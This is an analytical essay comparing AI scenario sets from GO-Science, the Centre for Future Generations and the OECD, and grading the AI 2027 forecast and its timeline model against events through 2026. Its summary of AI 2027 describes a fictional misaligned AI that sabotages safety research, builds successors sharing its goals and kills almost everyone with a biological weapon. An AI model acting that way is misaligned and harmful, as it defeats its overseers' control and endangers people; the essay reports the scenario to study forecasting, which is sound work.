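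The technique saves more work as the number of factors grows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, applied it to nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations but need only 144 checks of pairs. CFG judged, for instance, that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up AI research. That judgement alone ruled out 128 combinations. A mistaken judgement about one pair can therefore wrongly rule out a quarter of the combinations, and readers who see only the final set will not notice.

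GO-Science's checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help choose five, selected for diversity and interest rather than likelihood. After the vote, officials reintroduced intermediate values between the extremes by scoring each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis.

| Score in the 2023 set | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
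|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### The distance between two scenarios

Adding up the differences between two scenarios' scores gives the distance between them, which can be at most 20. Knife's Edge and AI Disappoints differ by 4 points on capability, 3 on use and 1 on cooperation, for a distance of 8. Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI have the same capability score but differ by 4 on access, 3 on safety, 3 on use and 1 on cooperation, for a distance of 11. By this measure, Knife's Edge, which has extremely capable AI, is closer to AI Disappoints than to a scenario with equally capable AI.

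The result depends on counting every axis equally. The order reverses if capability counts for more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other axes. If it counts double, for example, the distances become 12 and 11. No choice of weights is neutral, since a competition regulator may care mostly about access and a defence ministry about cooperation. The sum also treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, though the second may change the world far more.

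In 2026 GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI with Knife's Edge because the two overlapped, although their distance of 11 is the second largest of the ten in the set. Both scenarios dealt with AI that people might fail to control, and GO-Science evidently gave this shared theme more weight than the scores.

### Why a score of 1 rose between 2023 and 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the second set, keeps the method but rewrites the evidence and all the scenarios. It also separates the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it, giving six axes. This changes the distances, because a difference in jobs now counts as much as a difference in capability, instead of being only part of the score for use.

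| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

GO-Science plotted each row on a radar chart, with one spoke for each axis and the scores joined into a six-sided shape. The shape's area has no useful meaning, because a high score is good for security but bad for job displacement, and rearranging the spokes would change the area without changing any score. Some scores also vary within the report. The table uses the scores in the scenario headings, but an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, so a one-point difference in a distance means little.

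In the 2023 set, a capability score of 1 meant gradual improvement in systems that only responded to requests. In the 2026 set, AI with a score of 1 writes nearly all code by 2030, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It still struggles with open-ended work and with keeping skills it learns after release. GO-Science states that even this lowest score describes AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026.

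Subtracting a 2023 score from a 2026 score gives a meaningless number, because each scale covers only the outcomes that seemed plausible for 2030 when officials wrote it. Three years of progress had made the bottom of the old scale implausible, so they moved the bottom up. When GO-Science turned "Wild West" into Open Frontier, it cut the capability score from 3 to 1 to show that progress had slowed, yet the AI in Open Frontier may well be more capable than the AI in "Wild West".

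The scores are more useful within the 2026 set. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles from 2029, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. British growth also falls, because unemployed people spend less and much of the profit goes to American AI companies.

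GO-Science recommends "stress testing" policies against such differences. For example, a plan to retrain office workers to supervise AI systems could work well in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs involve overseeing AI. In Transformation Economy, it would prepare people for work that firms no longer need, and training for jobs that require physical presence would be better. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's capability in 2030, the government would not know which kind of training to fund.

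### Pace and concentration

CFG's *The future of AI* uses two axes, which are easier to remember than six. The first is pace, meaning whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress, or progress levels off and AI settles into narrower uses. The second is concentration, meaning whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. CFG describes five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings.

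CFG developed the five scenarios and ten endings from its nine factors and several rounds of expert comments. The two axes could not have produced them, because two axes with two settings each separate only four groups. The axes help readers find their way around the finished set.

CFG's map leaves out some of the differences between scenarios in GO-Science's 2026 set. If capability stands for pace and distribution for concentration, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are only 2 points apart on the map, compared with 10 points on all six axes. The map omits gaps of 4 points on cooperation, 2 on job displacement and 1 each on security and adoption, so it places a world with stable employment close to one with recession-level unemployment. This makes CFG's axes much less useful to an employment ministry than to someone studying who will control powerful AI.

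CFG also compares its scenarios on graphs. One shows scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks devised by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. CFG took 0.75 as the score for 2024, then typically added 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. After four years, the score reaches about 1 to 1.15 in the gradual scenarios and 1.55 to 1.75 in the fast ones.

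Because CFG chose the increments to fit the stories, the graph isn't evidence for them. CFG acknowledges this and advises readers to compare the trends rather than rely on any single value, much as Meadows and colleagues did when they left the scales off their graphs.

### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), mainly varies the pace of AI progress. In its four scenarios, progress stalls soon after 2025, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The paper scores AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

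| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if it slows | 2030 if it continues | 2030 if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring its own thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
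| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acting as a robot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The top of this scale is human ability, which stays fixed as AI improves, so a score of 3 should mean the same thing in 2024 and 2030. That makes it better than GO-Science's scale for comparing AI across years. However, it is coarse, because it gives a single whole number for problem solving even to a system that outperforms professional mathematicians but cannot plan a house move.

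The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their present rates relative to one another. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. If progress stalls overall, AI might still become better at coding and mathematics (AI as a Narrow Tool) or at checking its own work on simple computer tasks (Simple AI Agents). If progress slows, robots might do unexpectedly well (Simple Robots), or social skills might lag (Socially-Limited AI). If progress continues, AI might still fail to remember what it learns at work (Forgetful AI) or remain poor at physical tasks (Digital-Only AI). The variants of the fastest scenario are AGI, which scores 5 on all nine abilities, and superintelligence, which exceeds the scale on seven of them.

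The paper also graphs how AI's time horizon might grow, with each line following a published rule. In the boxes that accompany the scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues start from 137-minute software tasks, which AI completed half the time. Their evidence ends in October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would double eight times in that period and reach about 585 hours (137 × 2⁸ minutes).

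| Scenario | Rule | Software tasks in mid-2030, 50% success | Historical parallel in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4.6 hours | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 57 hours | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 585 hours | Computer chips over five decades |
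| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 730 hours | Cost of reading DNA, 2000 to 2020 |

The paper's third result, "24 days", means days of 24 hours, so a person working 40 hours a week would need just over 14 weeks for a task of that length. The boxes and the graph also use different success rates, 50% and 80% respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed software tasks of 217 minutes at 50% but only 26 minutes at 80%, so the same system's figure is about eight times lower on the graph.

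The rules are partly guesswork. The fastest scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". At 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it might not arrive until 2034. But the rule is explicit, so a reader who prefers another figure can work out the consequences.

GO-Science's three levels of progress correspond closely to the OECD's last three scenarios, and some of the descriptions are nearly the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups drew on some of the same people. Hobbs was one of the outside experts who helped GO-Science with its 2026 set, and both he and Docherty contributed to CFG's. All three groups will therefore tend to consider the same futures and overlook the same ones.

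### Scenarios without probabilities

None of the three groups says how likely its scenarios are. GO-Science puts the question outside the scope of its work. Hobbs and colleagues consider AI's progress too uncertain to estimate likelihoods, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. CFG considered adding likelihoods but left them out because it wanted policymakers to examine every possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

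Overlap also makes it hard to assign probabilities to the scenarios, especially the British ones. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another, so forecasters would first need boundaries between them. The four classes of Baum and colleagues also overlap. The OECD's software figures would make drawing boundaries fairly easy. Forecasters could give a probability to each of four ranges of task length, which cover every case without overlapping: below 5 hours, 5 to 57, 57 to 585, and above 585.

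The main objection is that readers will assign probabilities anyway, and may do it badly. Progress slows in two of GO-Science's five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader who treats the five as equally likely therefore gives these outcomes probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, based only on the number of scenarios in each group. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. Counting CFG's scenarios would therefore make open models look more dangerous than CFG believes they are.

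The UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its planning. It treated highly capable AI as a baseline and dropped the two slow scenarios, keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This may have been sensible, since the department mainly wanted to know how the health service should use advanced AI. But without published probabilities, a reader can't tell whether leaving out the slow scenarios was safe.

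Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what to expect in 2030, and the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some experts thought a stall or an acceleration was plausible, but neither was their central expectation. These answers give a rough ranking of the scenarios by likelihood. The ranking belongs beside the graph because, as with the Dallas chart, someone who looks only at the lines will miss it.

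### A future without British policy

GO-Science also left new UK government policies out of its scenarios so that officials could add one at a time and see what changes. If a scenario already included a retraining programme, officials using it to test such a programme would count the benefit twice. Officials can also use backcasting, which starts from a future they want and works back to the steps that would bring it about.

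A British government probably couldn't ignore mass unemployment for years, and GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios nevertheless assume this inaction, which almost certainly won't happen, and that matters for grading them later. If AI threatens millions of jobs in 2029 and Parliament responds with a large programme that saves half of them, the lower unemployment will not show that the Transformation Economy scenario was wrong.

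It is also hard to leave one government out of a scenario consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance agree on international safety standards. The alliance includes the United Kingdom, so the British government has apparently helped to write the standards. An official who wants to test a policy of joining such an agreement would find that the scenario already contains it. AI has also transformed public services, which would be difficult without decisions by the people who run them.

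The rule also made the first set gloomier. Most of the experts GO-Science spoke to thought that good outcomes would need government action, so the officials chose not to include a largely favourable future. They then commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the opportunities. That may reflect how people think about AI, but it may also reflect the scenarios they discussed. GO-Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to balance risks and opportunities.

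Hobbs and colleagues instead treat government action as one possible cause of faster or slower progress, along with investment and public opinion. This is more realistic, but it makes their scenarios less suitable for testing a law that would slow AI down, because the Progress Slows scenario might already be the result of such a law.

### What events had overtaken by the end of 2026

The most recent time horizon in any of these sets is METR's figure for February 2026, which GO-Science gives as 12 hours for software tasks at a success rate of about 50%. The figure for March 2024 was 4 minutes, so the time horizon grew 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. This calculation uses only two endpoints, so it is sensitive to errors in either, and people dispute how far anyone should extrapolate the measure. But newer systems can only raise the record, so barring measurement error,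 12 hours is the minimum time horizon for the best AI of December 2026.

The Progress Stalls scenario has already failed for software. Its ceiling for 2030 was 4.6 hours, and AI had passed that by the month the OECD published the paper. The scenario also fails at an 80% success rate if the ratio between GPT-5's results at 50% and 80% still holds. In that case, 12 hours at 50% corresponds to about 86 minutes at 80%, which is above the 52-minute ceiling obtained by doubling GPT-5's 26 minutes.

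The February figure was above all four of the OECD's projections. With a doubling every seven months from 137 minutes, AI would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027, or a month or two earlier under the accelerating rule. One reason for the gap is that the starting figure was out of date, since GPT-5 had already reached 217 minutes in August 2025. But starting from GPT-5 still gives only about six and a half hours for February 2026, little more than half the measured figure.

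The time horizon would now have to double only about once every 23 months to reach 57 hours in mid-2030, as in Progress Slows. To reach 585 hours, as in Progress Continues, it would have to double about every nine months, which is slower than the seven-month trend that the scenario was meant to continue. GO-Science also mentions early signs that the time horizon could rise to weeks. A time horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would exceed the 2030 level of Progress Slows in this field.

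In Progress Slows, AI in 2030 reasons at the level of a researcher. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it supports discoveries but is poor at producing new insights. AI systems had already proved famous open conjectures in mathematics by late 2026, so these descriptions understate AI's abilities in that field, though not necessarily in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer.

Of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints has so far proved the least accurate. Its capability score of 1 stood for systems that only respond to requests, but AI agents now work through long tasks with little help. GO-Science replaced it with Slow Burn because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively. AI Disappoints was more accurate in describing patchy use. In 2026 only about one in four British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

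CFG's Plateau scenario, finished in April 2025, has done badly on the same grounds. In it, funding for large data centres becomes harder to find from late 2025, and AI capabilities level off by late 2026. But outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, according to GO-Science, and capabilities have kept improving. CFG was right that coding agents would become routine before general-purpose ones, but this also happens in its faster scenarios, so it is no reason to prefer Plateau.

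AI has advanced beyond its 2025 level, but it could still plateau. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, so nothing that happened in 2026 could count against that slowdown. A ministry that still wants to prepare for a plateau should ask what would follow if the systems of December 2026 were the best available for years.

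Results in software and mathematics also overstate AI's overall progress, because developers can train AI most easily where a computer can check the answer. In the OECD's starting data, AI could control a simulated robot arm for tasks of less than two minutes, and the distance that self-driving cars covered without help was doubling only every 20 months. None of the sets has a newer figure for either. AI in 2030 might therefore be beyond Progress Continues in mathematics but still at the level of Progress Slows in warehouse work. Digital-Only AI, one of the OECD's variants, is closer to that outcome than any of the four main scenarios.

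## AI 2027: a single detailed story graded against events

The British and OECD scenarios briefly describe several futures, while *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a long story about one. It proceeds almost month by month and gives figures for company revenue, computing power and test scores, which make it unusually easy to check. The project also published the forecasting model behind its dates, so critics could examine that too.

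### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that are especially good at AI research. By early 2026, the company makes software progress 1.5 times as fast with the agents as people could alone. In early 2027, the agents are close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals a copy of them. Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence.

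Staff notice signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with theirs. For example, it seems to be sabotaging safety research. Somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story has a separate ending for each outcome of the vote.

If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and robots build factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs into one meant to serve both countries, without realising that both AIs are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everybody with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and its AI turns out to be trustworthy, though nobody has had time to confirm this.

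Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, said on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the team thought the race ending more likely, but included a good ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too confident. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. As a result, the good ending they published depends partly on luck. The project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the team thinks governments should do instead.

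In the race ending, humanity's long-run future is extinction, but the team was much less sure of that outcome than the story suggests. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of misaligned AI killing everybody below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

### How the team chose the year

Lifland wrote the scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team drew on more than a dozen war games with hundreds of participants, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The team also extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, and offered $100 to anyone who found an error.

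The war games start in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. According to the page, this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments may take extreme measures, and each game goes differently. In some, the AI follows human intentions, and a few end in a world war. The writers therefore had little confidence in what happens after April 2027, which is the part of the story most readers remember.

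The team started drafting the scenario in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before then as after. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story, and they all still considered it one of the most likely years.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. If the forecaster had to pick one year, they would pick 2027 because it is the most likely, even though they give a 70% chance that AGI comes later.

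In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers, including *The Guardian*, had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median of its new one, which made the team's change of mind look larger than it was. The complaint is fair, but the year in the title *AI 2027* invites the mistake, and Lifland accepts that the title was part of the problem.

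Choosing the most likely outcome at every step would also have made the story unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely surprising happens. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include a surprise, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team therefore included some specific events it considered unlikely, and the chance of the whole story coming true in detail was always tiny. Lifland recalls thinking that the AI's particular goals in the story were only 10% or 20% likely.

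### The first year's results

The low probability of the whole story doesn't prevent anyone from checking how fast events are moving along it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February 2026, describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed scenario with dates and numbers.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
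4. Make the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The comparison in step 3 gives a pace for each prediction. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, the leading AI company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so by a simple count the pace was about 33%.

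| Indicator | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Computing power used for the largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably little or no growth after February 2025 |

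The worst miss in the table is the bug-fixing score, which rose from 72% to 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, and total computing power was mostly on track.

The story's descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than its numerical predictions. It correctly predicted agents that could order food or fill in spreadsheets but that few people used, and more specialised coding agents that began to change how programmers work. Some of its other correct predictions were easy, as the AI Futures Project admits. For example, companies were already training AI systems to follow a written list of principles when the story came out.

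Overall, the project estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the pace its numerical predictions implied. The OECD's projections for software tasks, by contrast, had been too slow.

### From a pace to a date

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence lasts from the start of 2027 to the end. If publication in April 2025 counts as 2025.25, the takeoff starts 1.75 years later and ends 2.75 years later. At 65% of the pace, each of these periods takes 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as long:

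- Start: 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.94, or December 2027
- End: 2025.25 + 2.75/0.65 = 2029.48, or June 2029

This is how the project arrived at a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table applies the same calculation to other paces.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
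| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The project doesn't fully trust this calculation, because it expects companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the next few years. Allowing for this slowdown moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A bigger problem is that the calculation takes a pace measured in 2025, when progress came mostly from people, money and chips, and applies it to a takeoff driven by AI improving AI. If that effect turns out to be weak, events could follow the story at 65% of its speed until the end of 2027 and then fall further behind. As with *The Limits to Growth*, a good early fit is weak evidence of what will happen at the turning point.

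### What the pace number hides

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and put the pace of real events at roughly 70–90% of the story's. It considered the chapter on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", very accurate. The chapter on mid-2026 was further off, because in it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them top priority. But the story put China six months behind the leading American models, close to the measured seven.

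Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may come from changes in the grading rather than from an acceleration. In August the project dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a bug-fixing prediction that had gone badly. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, some of which had gone well. The August range also covers several ways of choosing and combining the indicators, whereas the 65% came from the project's preferred way. In February, other ways of combining them gave results from 58% to 84%.

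The method of averaging matters because some categories contain more predictions than others. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February were about computing power. Suppose all seven were on schedule and the other eight, in four other categories, were at 50%. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 73%, while averaging the five categories gives 60%. The project preferred to average categories because it is less interested in how many chips companies have than in what AI can do with them. That reason is sensible, and the choice produced a less flattering result, but averaging the predictions would also have been reasonable.

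One of the indicators is uplift, the number of times faster that people work with AI than without it. After publication, the project decided that it had overestimated the uplift of early 2025, so the pace of progress now depends on whether uplift is judged by its level or its gain. Suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 over a year, but it really rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The pace is zero by level, because uplift has only reached the story's starting point, but two-thirds by gain, because uplift rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3. The project acknowledges that "pace" is a less natural description in such cases.

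An error in one of the project's published graphs also changed the result for the coding time horizon. The time horizon had so far grown at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph.

The team also had to judge its own work. It published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet and reported its failures. Its biggest numerical error in August was about how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed more prominent to its members than a year earlier. They may be right, but people who work on AI all day are poorly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it.

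### What others made of the first year

The most complete check by another organisation is FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026). FutureSearch is only partly independent, because its forecasters contributed estimates to *AI 2027*, but they were the most sceptical contributors. They had thought the story far-fetched and now found many of its details "scarily close" to reality.

For example, the AI in the story becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The company at first limited access to about 40 organisations, which FutureSearch compares to OpenBrain keeping its best AI to itself.

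Some of the parallels are loose. In the story, OpenBrain restricts knowledge of its AI to a small group, but Anthropic announced Mythos publicly and described what it could do. FutureSearch also likens the firing of "AI safety sympathizers" in the story to the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge later blocked. In both cases the government treated concern about safety as disloyalty, but the story involves individual employees, while the Pentagon acted against a company that refused to drop its conditions for military use. Anyone who looks for resemblances in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It did note that China had been missing from events, four months before the project reached the same conclusion.

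FutureSearch doesn't give a pace. It moved its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task as well as a top company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The resemblances alarmed FutureSearch's forecasters, but they still expected the story's central event about four years later than it happens in the story.

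Some reader comments on the February grading suggested that 65% was too low. One reader felt that events had been only a little slower than the story, and another said that progress had been much faster than they expected, particularly in late 2025. Readers also complained that some predictions were too vague to grade, such as one that companies would update their models "frequently".

### How the forecast dates moved

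Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept unusually complete records of their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
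| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates moved later after publication, partly because AI progressed more slowly than in the story and partly because the team found mistakes in its model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original model that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

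In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is slightly weaker than a superhuman coder, and arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo and Lifland were impressed by the latest coding agents, and FutureSearch reports that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of the 5.5 they had assumed. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

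By then the AI Futures Project had added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

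The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study. Starting there, the gain would need almost nine doublings, and the automated coder would arrive around April 2030. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward by more than two and a half years, to about September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because he chose the main numbers for all three. The project admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures.

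The August forecasts are also for a slightly different question, because they assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. If a treaty delayed the automated coder until 2035, that would not show that a median of 2028 had been wrong.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The original dates came from a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the story. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts in March 2025, when the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and sets the first doubling at 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which later doublings also take 4.5 months. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's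 probabilities were similar.

Superexponential growth of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes time T and each one takes a fraction a less time than the last, the total time for endless doublings is

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T/a

With Lifland and Jurkovic's figures, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Until then, the time horizon t months after the start is 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.58.

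The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that doubles every four months. Neither includes the extra speed that AI might add to research.

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| December 2025 | 71 minutes | 65 minutes |
| December 2026 | 9.5 hours | 16 hours |
| December 2027 | 76 hours | 1,500 hours |
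| June 2028 | 215 hours | 71 working years |
| December 2028 | 609 hours | Infinite |

After nine months the two curves are so close that no measurement could tell them apart, and the superexponential one is slightly lower. The good result for time horizons in the February grading therefore can't show that superexponential growth is under way. The curves are further apart by December 2026, which makes measurements more useful, but the evidence is getting worse. Lifland told AXRP that the best AI systems could do nearly all of METR's existing tasks, so the test can hardly measure longer horizons.

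Lifland has a reason to expect AI to reach an infinite time horizon. A time horizon is finite only because AI fails more often as tasks get longer. If AI eventually becomes better than people at every task, including noticing and correcting its own mistakes over long periods, it may succeed most of the time at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would have no limit. He also thinks that a system able to do hundred-year tasks would need few new skills for five-hundred-year ones, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones requires many.

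Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential growth has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because AI can keep trying until the result is right. That would support the shape of the curve in one favourable field, but much of AI research is harder to check.

However, the argument for an infinite horizon doesn't establish when it would be reached. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape perhaps the biggest limitation of the method, and says the original assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last just seemed "roughly reasonable". The horizon would become infinite in September 2032 if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, or in September 2027 if each took 15% less.

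### titotal's critique

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published the most thorough attack on the model in June 2025. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who had first intended to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail.

One objection is that the time until the curve becomes infinite, T/a, doesn't depend on what AI can do at the start. With a starting horizon of a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still become infinite in December 2028. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. This shows that T and a, the two numbers chosen largely by judgement, almost entirely determine the forecast date. It doesn't refute the curve, because real AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would hardly be doubling it every 4.5 months.

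The superexponential curve also lets forecasters predict similar dates while disagreeing widely about what AI must be able to do by then. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six working weeks, while Lifland thought it would need ten working years, about 80 times as long. If the time horizon doubles steadily every 4.5 months, AI reaches these thresholds 28 months apart. On the superexponential curve, it reaches them less than eight months apart.

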